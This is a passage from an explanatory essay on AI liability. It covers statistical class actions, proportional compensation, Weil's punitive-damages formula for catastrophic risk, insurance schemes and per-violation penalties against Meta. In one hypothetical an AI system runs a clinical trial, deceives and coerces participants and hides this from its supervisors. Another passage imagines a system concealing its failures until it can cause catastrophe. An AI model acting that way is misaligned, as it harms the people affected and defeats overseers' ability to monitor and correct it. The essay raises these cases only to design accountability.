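The main American authority against this view is *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), a claim on behalf of about 1.5 million women that Wal-Mart had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. A lower court had approved a plan to examine a sample of the claims, find the percentage that were valid and the average back pay due, and apply both numbers to the rest. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula". According to Peter Salib's article *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions*, the Court concluded that the plan violated the class action rules, the statute that authorizes those rules, and the constitutional right to due process. The worry was that Wal-Mart would lose its chance to show that it had treated a particular woman fairly.

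That objection is serious where the defendant could mount an individual defence. Wal-Mart's managers had made separate decisions about each woman, and some of them presumably had good reasons. A firm whose chatbot answers at random has no such defence to lose, because the randomness prevents both the firm and the customer from showing how she would have been treated without the bias.

Wal-Mart also won because the women could not show anything connecting the decisions of thousands of managers. Wilf-Townsend observes that this part of the case would have been much easier if one algorithm had made the decisions, since experts can test a single system for bias. Renters have already brought such claims against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. But AI also lets companies treat each customer differently where they once treated everyone alike. The owner of a chatbot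 that has a million different conversations can argue that each one is a separate case.

In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Supreme Court allowed workers at a meat plant to prove their unpaid hours from a sample, because each worker could have used the same sample in an individual suit. Legal scholars disagree about how much the ruling revived statistical proof. It would probably help patients whose disease a badly designed diagnostic system had missed, if a sound system would reliably have caught it. Each patient could use a rerun of her own scan as evidence, so a class could too. The ruling helps the brokerage customers less, because a rerun does not show what would have happened to any individual customer.

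*TransUnion* is a further obstacle in federal court, where a judge who knows that 4,000 of 5,000 claimants lost nothing may well refuse to award damages to all of them. Even among advocates of mass recovery, statistical adjudication has been much less popular than class actions, according to *Random Sampling of and in Adjudications* (2025).

### Radiation and the nuclear industry

Proportional payment has long been used outside the courts. In the late 1970s, families of workers who had died of cancer sued British Nuclear Fuels, and some of the cases lasted more than five years. The company and its trade unions then agreed to replace litigation with a formula. Prospect's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), a union's guide for its members, explains that the scheme began in 1982 and uses a worker's radiation records to estimate the probability that radiation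 at work caused the cancer. Payments start at a probability of 20% and rise in steps. Workers do not have to prove that the employer was at fault.

The calculation is the attributable fraction under another name. CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* gives the version that US law uses for its own nuclear workers:

probability of causation = risk from radiation / (baseline risk + risk from radiation)

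If a worker with cancer had a 4% chance of getting it anyway and radiation added one percentage point, the probability that radiation caused it is 20%. That is just enough for a payment under Britain's compensation scheme, but a British court would have awarded nothing. Most other compensation schemes would also have paid nothing. The IAEA's *Methods for estimating the probability of cancer from occupational radiation exposure* (1996) reports that they generally required radiation to be a more likely cause than everything else combined.

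The name "probability of causation" is misleading for the reasons Greenland and Robins gave. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences objected to it in 1984 and proposed "assigned share" instead. *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine* recounts the committee's point that the number describes the worker's group, and that officials assign it to the worker in order to pay him. Totalling harm for the group and sharing it out works the same way. An advantage of this approach is that a court can count years of healthy life lost, the measure Greenland and Robins preferred, without first deciding who lost them.

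The British scheme is only roughly proportional. If a thousand workers with cancer each had a 10% probability that radiation was the cause, radiation would have caused about a hundred of the cancers, but none of the workers would be paid. The scheme is also small. A minister told Parliament that it had made 75 awards by the end of 1997, worth just over £3.25 million in total (Hansard, 1998). That averages five awards a year and about £43,000 per award.

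Its success depends on conditions that AI companies do not yet meet. Scientists have studied radiation and cancer for decades, and many employers measured each worker's dose. Even so, Pinks and Frusher, in *The Compensation Culture*, describe records lost in fires, floods and office moves, and note that the law required employers to keep some records for only two years. Administrators can sometimes estimate a missing dose from those of colleagues. The AI equivalent of a dose record is a log of what the system showed each user, and such shares would be much harder to calculate if a company deleted its logs.

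### Ally Financial and the guessing of race

US regulators came close to using proportional payment in a discrimination case in 2013. Ally Financial, a large lender, bought car loans from dealers and let them add a markup to the interest rate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Department of Justice concluded that dealers had charged minority borrowers higher markups than similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages for more than 235,000 borrowers, plus an $18 million penalty. The investigation covered about 2.1 million loans from some 12,000 dealers, according to *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013), a summary by the law firm Goodwin.

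The agencies did not know any borrower's race, because the law forbids car dealers to ask. They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from the person's surname and address. They could then add up these probabilities to estimate how many Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers Ally had and how much more those borrowers had paid. According to the order, the overcharge was more than $300 on each of 100,000 loans to Black borrowers and more than $200 on each of 135,000 loans to Hispanic and Asian borrowers, or at least $57 million in all.

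Dividing the money was harder. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a hostile report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, quotes at length from the CFPB's internal slides. One option was to pay in proportion to probability. A borrower who had paid $200 too much and had a 40% chance of belonging to a minority would get $80. Officials saw that this would reach more of the real victims but would also send money to many white borrowers. The other option was to pay in full every borrower whose probability was above a cut-off. A high cut-off would miss most victims, and to include as many people as they had announced, officials would have to set it at only 30% to 40%.

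Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto Lending Policies* (2016) describes the mixture the agencies settled on. People who were very likely to belong to a minority got a cheque unless they opted out, people with a moderate probability had to opt in, and anyone else could come forward. No one had to swear to their race. The government sent 419,669 letters to find the 235,000 borrowers, according to Auto Remarketing's *House seeks stoppage of Ally settlement distribution*.

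*Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), a study for the lenders' trade association, tested the method on mortgage borrowers whose race was known. With a cut-off of 80%, the method identified only 24.2% of the Black borrowers, and 22.4% of the people it classified as Black were not. In the CFPB's own test, on different data, it identified 39% of the Black borrowers. Both results show that the method identifies individuals poorly, but under this view many such errors are acceptable if the total is right.

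The total was also wrong, which is a more serious problem for this view. Adding up the probabilities gave 32,415 Black borrowers when there were 23,036, an overcount of 41%. In the CFPB's test, the overcount was 21%. The estimated gap in interest rates between Black and white borrowers was 14.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) using their actual race, but 26.4 using their estimated race. Errors cancel out in a large group only if they are random. These were not, since the method was less accurate for people with higher incomes and credit scores.

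Baines and Courchane also show how a group comparison can suggest discrimination even when no dealer discriminates. One dealer might add 200 basis points to every loan and another of the same size might add 150. If Black customers make up 60% of the first dealer's trade and 20% of the second's, Black borrowers pay about 21 basis points more on average than other borrowers, close to the gaps the regulators alleged against Ally. The study had an industry sponsor, but the arithmetic is sound. After adjusting for flaws in the method and for differences between loans, Baines and Courchane still found gaps of 6 to 9 basis points, which they considered trivial. Totalling harm for the group is meant to count small losses like these, which add up over millions of loans.

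### Aggregate damages in Britain

British law goes further than American law in competition cases. Since 2015 the Competition Appeal Tribunal has been able to award aggregate damages, one sum for a whole class, without assessing what any member lost. In *Merricks v Mastercard*, Walter Merricks claimed about £14 billion for some 46 million people, arguing that Mastercard's unlawful fees had raised shop prices for everyone, including people who paid cash. The tribunal at first refused to let the case proceed, partly because he planned to share the money without regard to each person's loss. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that this plan was no reason to block the case, because Parliament had changed the usual rule that damages must match individual loss.

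Merricks had claimed about £300 per person but settled for £200 million, which is less than £5 per person before costs. The tribunal approved the settlement in 2025. The low settlement suggests how speculative a total can be when it depends on how millions of shops set their prices over 16 years, though it does not prove that the harm was small.

*Kent v Apple* produced an award after a full trial. In October 2025 the tribunal found that Apple had charged app developers excessive commission and that the developers had passed half of the excess on to users. It applied that proportion to the whole class, although some developers must have passed on more and others less. Rachael Kent, who brought the claim for millions of iPhone and iPad users, valued the damages at up to £1.5 billion. Apple knows what each user bought, so each user's share can match their spending much more closely than it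 could in *Merricks*.

### Flat payments in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that some of them repay tens of thousands of euros in benefits. An algorithm that helped choose whom to investigate used nationality as a factor. In late 2020 the government offered €30,000 to every parent it had wronged, regardless of how much they had lost, and more than 40,000 parents have since qualified. Parents who had lost more could ask a committee for the rest, but they had to prove their losses in detail, and many have waited years.

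The officials knew who the families were, and the flat sum meant they did not have to work out how much each family had lost through debts, lost jobs and broken relationships. It overpaid some families and underpaid others. That was probably acceptable, because the government had already ruined people by demanding paperwork. The option to claim more protected those with the largest losses, and a flat payment without it would have been much harder to justify.

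### Awards in the three cases

In case A, the company pays $5 million, the same as under individual proof, but the court needs less evidence. If the company had lost its records, an economist's estimate of the total would be enough, and the court could divide the money equally or in proportion to what each person spent. It could give any unclaimed money to a charity.

In case B, the company pays $5 million instead of nothing. Each of the thirty injured users gets a third of $500,000, or about $167,000. The ten people the system injured receive $1.67 million between them, and the other twenty receive $3.33 million for injuries they would have suffered anyway.

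In case C, there is no loss to total until the disaster happens, so the result is the same as under individual proof.

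## The view that developers should pay for the risk they create

In case C, supporters of a third view would charge the company $5 million a year for as long as it runs the system, without waiting for the disaster to happen. That amount is the expected yearly harm from a 0.1% annual chance of a $5 billion loss.

Supporters of this view argue that a company that expects to pay for all the harm it is likely to cause will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm, while one that expects to pay less will stop too early. Suppose a redesign in case C would cost $1 million a year and halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth doing. But if the company has only $500 million in assets, it cannot lose more than that in court, and its own expected loss is $500,000 a year. The redesign would save it only $250,000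 of that, so it will probably not make the change.

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it would owe. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Any award on that scale would bankrupt the company responsible, so it has no financial reason to care whether the harm could be even larger.

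### Dividing the harm by the chance of liability

Companies also pay too little when victims do not sue or cannot prove who harmed them. In a 1998 article on punitive damages, the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave a simple correction:

total damages = harm / probability that the company is held liable

If a company does $100,000 of harm and has a one in four chance of having to pay, a court that finds it liable should award $400,000. Of this, $100,000 is compensation and $300,000 is punitive damages. The company then pays an average of $100,000 each time it does such harm, which equals the harm done.

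In case A, a company with a one in five chance of getting caught would owe $25 million for its $5 million overcharge. Suppose only 15 of the 30 injured users in case B sue. A court that shares out damages by probability would double each payment, from about $167,000 to $333,000, so that the company still pays $5 million.

Under this rule, punitive damages depend on how likely victims are to notice the harm and sue, and have little to do with blame. An ordinary mistake that few victims notice may justify large punitive damages, while a malicious act in front of witnesses justifies none if the victim is sure to sue. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says that courts have not taken Polinsky and Shavell's advice, and suggests that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way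 for society to express disapproval.

### Weil's proposal

The multiplier does not help in case C, because the company would be unable to pay even if everyone knew its system had caused the disaster. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive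 damages.

Weil would also make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. Under negligence law, a victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. That is hard when nobody knows how to make the system safe, and courts do not usually accept that the developer should not have built it. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks judges could classify training and deploying some AI systems as abnormally dangerous too.

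The clinical trial example leaves out one step. The developer expects to pay the full $2 billion only if an incident like the trial was certain to happen. If it thought the chance was 10%, it would expect to pay $200 million, far too little. Weil's general formula corrects for this:

punitive damages = *N* × (*L* / *E*) × *w*

Here *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, *L* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *E* is the total compensable losses the developer should have expected. Dividing by *E* makes the award larger when incidents are rarer.

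The weight *w* depends on an elasticity, which measures how much precautions against this kind of incident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the incidents would also halve that risk, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce it by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. The weight is this elasticity divided by the average for all compensable harms. A case in which the system deceived its supervisors would therefore lead to much higher punitive damages than one in which it miscalculated a dose, because precautions against deception would do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

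Suppose that the system in case C also has a 10% chance each year of causing a related $2 million incident, and that it causes no other kind of incident, so *w* is 1. Expected compensable losses are $200,000 a year. The punitive damages for an incident are $5 million × ($2 million / $200,000), or $50 million, which is 25 times the victims' loss. The company pays this about once every ten years, an average of $5 million a year.

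If two kinds of $2 million incident each have a 10% yearly chance, and their elasticities are 1 and 0.2, the average elasticity is 0.6. The first kind then carries about $41.7 million in punitive damages and the second about $8.3 million. The total expected charge is still $5 million a year.

The award depends heavily on how common the smaller incidents are. The figures below are for case C with a single kind of $2 million incident.

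| Yearly chance of an incident | Punitive damages per incident | Ratio to the victims' loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 million | 5 to 1 |
| 10% | $50 million | 25 to 1 |
| 1% | $500 million | 250 to 1 |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | 2,500 to 1 |

In the last row, the punitive damages are as large as the cost of the disaster, which the company could not pay. The proposal therefore works only if related incidents are much more common than catastrophes.

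### The constitutional limits on punitive damages

The US Supreme Court has held that very high punitive damages can violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it overturned an award of $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards would be valid if the ratio of punitive damages to compensation exceeded single digits. If a court limited the ratio in case C to 9 to 1, the company would pay $18 million per incident instead of $50 million. It would expect to pay $1.8 million a year, or 36% of the risk it creates. Weil's clinical trial award, at 200 to 1, is much further above a single-digit ratio.

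The Court said that a ratio above this limit may be acceptable if a particularly bad act causes only a small economic loss, or if the injury is hard to detect. Later in 2003, a federal appeals court upheld awards of $186,000 in punitive damages and $5,000 in compensation, a ratio of 37 to 1, to each of two guests bitten by bedbugs at a motel. Judge Richard Posner's opinion used Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning that someone who gets caught half the time should pay twice as much. But the motel knowingly rented out infested rooms, and it is harder to call a $2 million loss small.

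*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably a more serious obstacle. A smoker's widow had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit, although it may consider their injuries when judging how badly the company behaved. Courts had sometimes counted potential harm too. In a 1993 dispute over oil and gas rights, the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. But in *Williams* the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. In case C, nearly all of the $5 billion loss would fall on people outside the lawsuit.

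Weil accepts that these barriers are formidable, but replies that state courts and legislatures can drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and that some precedents support high ratios. On AXRP, he adds that a statute would give developers fair warning, which would meet part of the Supreme Court's concern. A warning would help with the ratio, since the Court has worried about penalties that a defendant could not foresee. It would help less with *Williams*, where the Court also objected that a company cannot defend itself against the claims of people who are not in court.

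Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests diverting part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The participants in his clinical trial example would then get smaller windfalls for a danger they shared with everyone else, but the jury would still be charging the developer for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

### Unreliable estimates and missing incidents

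Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects to Weil's proposal on four grounds. The proposal would require a major change across all of tort law, related incidents may be hard to find, and courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without using all the available information. The signal to developers would also be so indirect and noisy that they might invest in good lawyers rather than safety.

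Weil replies that juries need not estimate risk accurately in each case, as long as their errors are not consistently too high or too low. He also argues that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk, including a regulator, needs at least a rough estimate of its size, and that a jury is better informed because it has seen how the system failed. This is only partly convincing. A regulator can require a safety test without deciding whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.01%, but a jury using Weil's formula would award ten times as much at the higher figure. Jurors who have just heard from injured patients may also favor that figure.

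The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a fixed formula to limit this discretion. Punitive damages would rise with the number of items an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks the formula only appears simpler, because many of the items are matters of degree and it does not track the risk closely.

Weil largely agrees with his critics about the scarcity of incidents, but he says that many aren't needed, because a developer that expects even one costly case has a reason to be careful. If a legislature announced the rule in advance, developers might take enough care that no court ever had to apply it. But in *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) concedes that the method fails for catastrophes unlikely to give any warning. The most dangerous kind of system, one capable enough to hide its failures until it could do enormous damage, would also be the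 least likely to produce an early lawsuit.

Developers might also prevent the warning incidents without reducing the danger. Suppose a filter costing $300,000 a year would prevent every $2 million incident in case C but leave the chance of the disaster unchanged. The company would buy it, because it would save $5.2 million a year in expected damages. The filter would spare the public $200,000 a year of small harms, but the public would still face the whole $5 million risk, and the company would no longer pay anything for it.

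Weil's formula accounts for partial suppression. If the filter only halved the incidents, to 5% a year, the punitive damages for each would double to $100 million and the expected charge would stay at $5 million. But the court must know the new rate, and the formula fails if the filter removes the incidents completely. Weil acknowledges the problem and answers that courts should give heavy weight to elasticity, so that punitive damages fall on incidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That helps if a system has several kinds of incident, some of them closely tied to the catastrophe. If it has only one kind, the weight is 1 however weak the connection, because the formula compares each elasticity with the average.

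A developer can also avoid learning about the risk. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that society relies on them to discover. Under Weil's proposal, an internal memo estimating a 0.1% chance of disaster would be the plaintiffs' best evidence. Weil would base the award on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But if the developer never investigated, outsiders would find it hard to prove what an investigation would have revealed. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts need the power to check developers' work in advance.

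He also prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it lets courts consider benefits that a developer brings to other people but cannot charge for. A company that pays for all the harm it does but earns money from only some of the good may hold back a worthwhile system. Weil replies that governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on others for free.

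### Charging before anything goes wrong

All the difficulties with related incidents disappear if the company pays for the risk in advance.

One way is to make insurance compulsory. Weil would require developers to buy cover that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. A developer that could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough capital from investors instead could not deploy the system. An insurer covering the full loss in case C would charge at least $5 million a year, plus its costs and a return on the capital it holds against a $5 billion claim. If the insurer could see that the redesign halved the risk, it would charge roughly half as much. The developer would then have a good reason to spend the $1 million, even if its managers did not believe in the danger.

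Insurers cannot cover every loss, however. Weil said on AXRP that existing policies tended to top out at around $10 billion, and that he would still rely on punitive damages for anything beyond what insurers will cover. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability for companies could hurt the people it is meant to protect through its effect on the cost of insuring against injury.

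A tax on risk is simpler, because no plaintiff would have to sue and the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages would not apply. Economists have long recommended taxing polluters in proportion to the harm they do to others, and in case C the tax would be $5 million a year. But a government needs something to tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whoever emits it, while two AI systems of the same size can carry very different risks. Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, objects that a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers alike. The tax would also pay for very little of the damage, since after ten years it would have raised $50 million, or 1% of the cost of the disaster.

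#### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes combining a tax with insurance. Governments usually end up helping the victims of a major disaster whether or not they have promised to, so he thinks they should charge for this in advance. Developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size, and the government would cover the losses if a disaster happened. The fee would be based on a regular survey of experts about the risk, and the money would help fund safety research. Trout admits that no government could pay out after a catastrophe that ended humanity, but the fee would still give developers a reason to make one less likely.

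The fee has to depend on how careful each company is. Trout points out that US nuclear plants paid for a similar government guarantee according to their maximum power output. An operator could reduce its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

#### Nuclear and oil-spill funds

The guarantee for nuclear plants comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now has three layers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything above that.

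Suppose ten AI developers had a similar arrangement and shared the second layer equally. In case C, insurers would pay $500 million of the $5 billion loss and each developer would pay $450 million. The victims would be much more likely to be paid than if they relied on one company with $500 million in assets. But the developer that caused the disaster would pay no more than each of its nine competitors. Trout and colleagues hope that companies sharing losses this way would police each other, as members of an industry-owned nuclear insurer do. That is plausible for a small group whose members can inspect one another's safety work, but less plausible for rivals racing to release products.

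*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a similar structure in Europe. Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million and the member states together at least €300 million. All claims go to the plant's operator, so victims do not have to work out who was at fault. Tran doubts that this would work as well for AI. A nuclear plant has one large operator, whereas a harmful AI product may come from a start-up that adapted another company's model, and it is unclear which company should pay. Public money is also harder to justify when private companies keep the profits.

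Like the nuclear scheme, oil-spill funds are a good way to pay victims quickly, but they do not charge companies less for reducing risk. When a tanker spill costs more than the shipowner has to pay, an international fund compensates the victims up to a higher limit. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea finance the fund, and they pay the same amount per tonne whether or not they hire safer tankers.

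Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for advanced AI because it limits what companies have to pay. He argues that the limit is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know what rules make a plant safe, but that nobody can yet write such rules for AI. Trout and colleagues reply that a government can demand safety measures and contributions in return for its guarantee. Much depends on the terms, since they also describe the US guarantee for terrorism insurance as a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has made the insured less careful.

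### How insurers treated AI risk in 2026

Insurance can make developers more careful only if the premium depends on how they behave. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) was in ordinary policies that did not mention AI. Insurers had not priced this "silent" cover, so a careless company paid no more for it than a careful one. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The report's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance and would benefit if more businesses bought it.

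Insurers have begun to clarify whether they cover AI risks, often by excluding them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026, and the insurer W. R. Berkley filed much broader ones. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the possible combinations. Just over half were offers of cover, more than a quarter were ambiguous and about a fifth were exclusions. The study relied largely on marketing material, so it probably overstates what insurers would pay for.

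There is little sign yet that insurance coverage matches the risks from AI. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. It recorded none involving model drift, the gradual decline in a system's accuracy as conditions change. Yet seven insurance products covered losses from drift, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers may have good reasons for this, since reported incidents don't show how often customers claim or how much the claims cost. But none of the AI insurers studied had published the detailed loss records that would help outsiders check their prices.

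Insurers are most reluctant to cover a single failure that hits many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered this accumulated loss. Investors could in principle take on some of it through catastrophe bonds, which pay a high return but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. But nobody has yet agreed on a measurable event that would trigger such a bond for AI.

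Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, which would include the $5 billion loss in case C. But the policies on sale are far smaller. Two of the specialist AI policies in Leung and colleagues' list have limits of $25 million and $50 million, and the larger would cover 1% of the loss in case C. A law that required cover for the full loss would probably keep the system off the market until insurers offered much larger policies.

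## The view that penalties should follow the breach, not the harm

Supporters of a fourth view would penalize AI companies for breaking rules, much as police fine drivers for speeding. Police check a driver's speed against the limit and look up the fine, without waiting for a crash or estimating how much danger the driver caused. Legislators would decide what an AI company must or must not do. If an enforcer proved that the company broke a rule, it would pay a civil penalty whether or not anyone could show a loss.

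Penalizing the breach avoids the hardest questions that the other three views raise. A court doesn't have to identify the ten people the system injured in case B, work out what an honest chatbot would have recommended, or estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. In the *TransUnion* example, the woman who got home safely ahead of a reckless driver could not sue him, but the police could still have fined him.

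Supporters also expect such penalties to deter better. Without a fight over causation, cases should be cheaper and faster, so an agency can bring more of them and companies will be more certain of paying. The Meta cases support this only weakly, because New Mexico and the states that took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, all sued in 2023 and none had a result until 2026.

A flat fine also gives a company little reason to limit how many people a breach affects, since it would owe, say, $1 million whether the number was ten or ten million. Legislators often deal with this by setting a penalty for each violation. Someone then has to decide what counts as one violation, which can affect the total far more than the amount set for each.

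### Liability for exposure alone

Under some statutes, anyone exposed to an unlawful tool can claim a fixed sum without showing that it did them any harm. Lawyers call this per se liability, because the act is wrong in itself. The Illinois biometric law, for example, awards $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Legislators had good reason to want companies to take care before any data leaked, because people can't change a stolen fingerprint as they can a password.

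White Castle's potential liability of $17 billion came from the way courts counted violations. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the company broke the law every time an employee scanned a finger, though it added that trial judges could award less than the full amount. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once. With 9,500 employees, the maximum for the same scans would be $47.5 million. White Castle had already settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee.

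*Baker v. CVS* applied an older statute to AI. Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors on job applicants, defines the term broadly enough to cover devices that claim to assess honesty, and sets a minimum award of $500 per violation. Brendan Baker recorded a video interview for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS. He alleged that software had analysed his facial expressions and voice to score qualities such as integrity. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss his claim against CVS, and they later settled.

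A claim like Baker's does not require proof that he lost the job because of the software. An applicant whom CVS would have rejected anyway could claim the same $500 as one who lost a career because of a bad score. That is too much for the first and far too little for the second, but it lets both sue even though neither could have reconstructed how the system reached its decision. Fixed penalties are much better suited to tools that a legislature wants nobody to use than to useful systems with an ordinary flaw.

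### Counting teenagers in New Mexico

In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million. The state had accused the company of misleading the public about dangers on Facebook and Instagram, including child sexual exploitation, and of "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. Expert Institute reports that the jurors found 37,500 violations on each of the two claims, which at the maximum penalty came to $187.5 million per claim.

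The state had asked for much more, about $2.09 billion. Its lawyer, Linda Singer, multiplied an estimated 208,700 teenage users by $5,000 and then by two, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, complained that he had first seen the calculation during closing arguments and that the state had called no expert to support it.

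Huff also argued that there was no evidence that any teenager in the state had seen any of the 42 misleading statements the state attributed to Meta. He called the state's number of users fake, according to The Verge's *Meta's reckoning over kids safety is in the hands of two juries* (2026), while Singer said it came from Meta's own data. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) puts 37,500 at a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of about 150,000, fewer than the users the state counted. The state's number could have come from Meta's data and still been too high, because teenagers with accounts on both platforms may have been counted twice.

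The jury did not explain its figure in court. One juror, Linda Payton, told reporters that the jurors had compromised on the number of teenagers affected but chose the maximum penalty because she thought each child was worth it (Newsday, 2026). This reasoning is close to how a jury thinks about compensation, although the money goes to the state. In effect, the jurors estimated the size of a harmed group, as a court would under the second view, but without an epidemiologist or a control group.

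The table shows how much depended on the unit. Each row applies the $5,000 maximum to one of the two claims.

| What counts as one violation | Violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 42 | $210,000 |
| Each teenager affected, as the jury estimated | 37,500 | $187.5 million |
| Each teenager harmed, if 21% of users were | about 43,800 | about $219 million |
| Each teenage user | 208,700 | about $1.04 billion |

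The 21% is the state's estimate of the share of teenage users who experienced harm on Meta's platforms. Singer used it in a second calculation for the jury, which Bloomberg Government reports as $1.3 billion. But penalties on both claims for 21% of 208,700 users total about $438 million, so the larger figure must also depend on some other count.

The penalty in the first row is based on what Meta said, and the penalty in the last row on how many people might have heard it. Neither requires proof of harm, and the last is almost 5,000 times the first. The jury chose a figure between them by asking how many teenagers Meta had affected, although a penalty for the breach was supposed to make that question unnecessary. Meta is appealing, and a judge has since ordered it to pay a further $567 million for abatement.

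### The $1.4 trillion figure

The same dispute arose on a much larger scale in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of deceiving the public and designing features that kept teenagers using its apps compulsively. Another 25 states joined them in claims under the federal law on children's online privacy. In July 2026 Meta said in a court filing that the four states were seeking $1.4 trillion, nearly its whole market value. The states' filings were sealed, but Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026) reports that at a June hearing they described multiplying the fines in state law by an estimated number of young people affected.

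Insurance Journal calls the $1.4 trillion penalties, but Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta faces pivotal US trial in Oakland after bruising year in court*, calls it disgorgement, meaning profits a wrongdoer has to give up. Profits can hardly account for all of it, since Meta's worldwide revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the states were probably relying mostly on penalties.

In *The Trillion-Dollar Lawsuit Against Meta Doesn't Compute*, a critical article for the free-market think tank the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) explains how the count could grow so large. The states proposed to count teenagers who merely held an account, or who used the apps for more than a set time per day in a given month, with thresholds as low as half an hour. If each month counts separately, a teenager who passed the threshold every month for five years would add 60 violations.

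Half an hour a day is a very low threshold for compulsive use, and Loesel notes that research linking social media to poor mental health generally finds the risk above three hours. The states' expert on profits ran his calculations at thresholds from half an hour to five hours. Choosing among them means deciding how much use is harmful. The states did not have to settle that dose-response question to prove a breach, but it arose again when they asked for money.

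JURIST's *Meta says state AGs seek $1.4T over youth safety claims* reports Meta's objections that each penalty must correspond to a "separate, affirmative act", and that the states had counted teenagers whether or not they had encountered the features at issue and had counted some users more than once.

The complaint about unexposed users is strong. If a company lies to the public, the state can reasonably punish the lie without tracing who heard it, but if the state sets the penalty per person deceived, it should have some evidence of how many people were deceived. A survey of teenagers and parents could have provided a rough estimate. The strength of the complaint about double counting depends on why the violations were counted twice. A legislature may create two separate offences and punish a company for both, but a company shouldn't pay twice because one teenager has two accounts.

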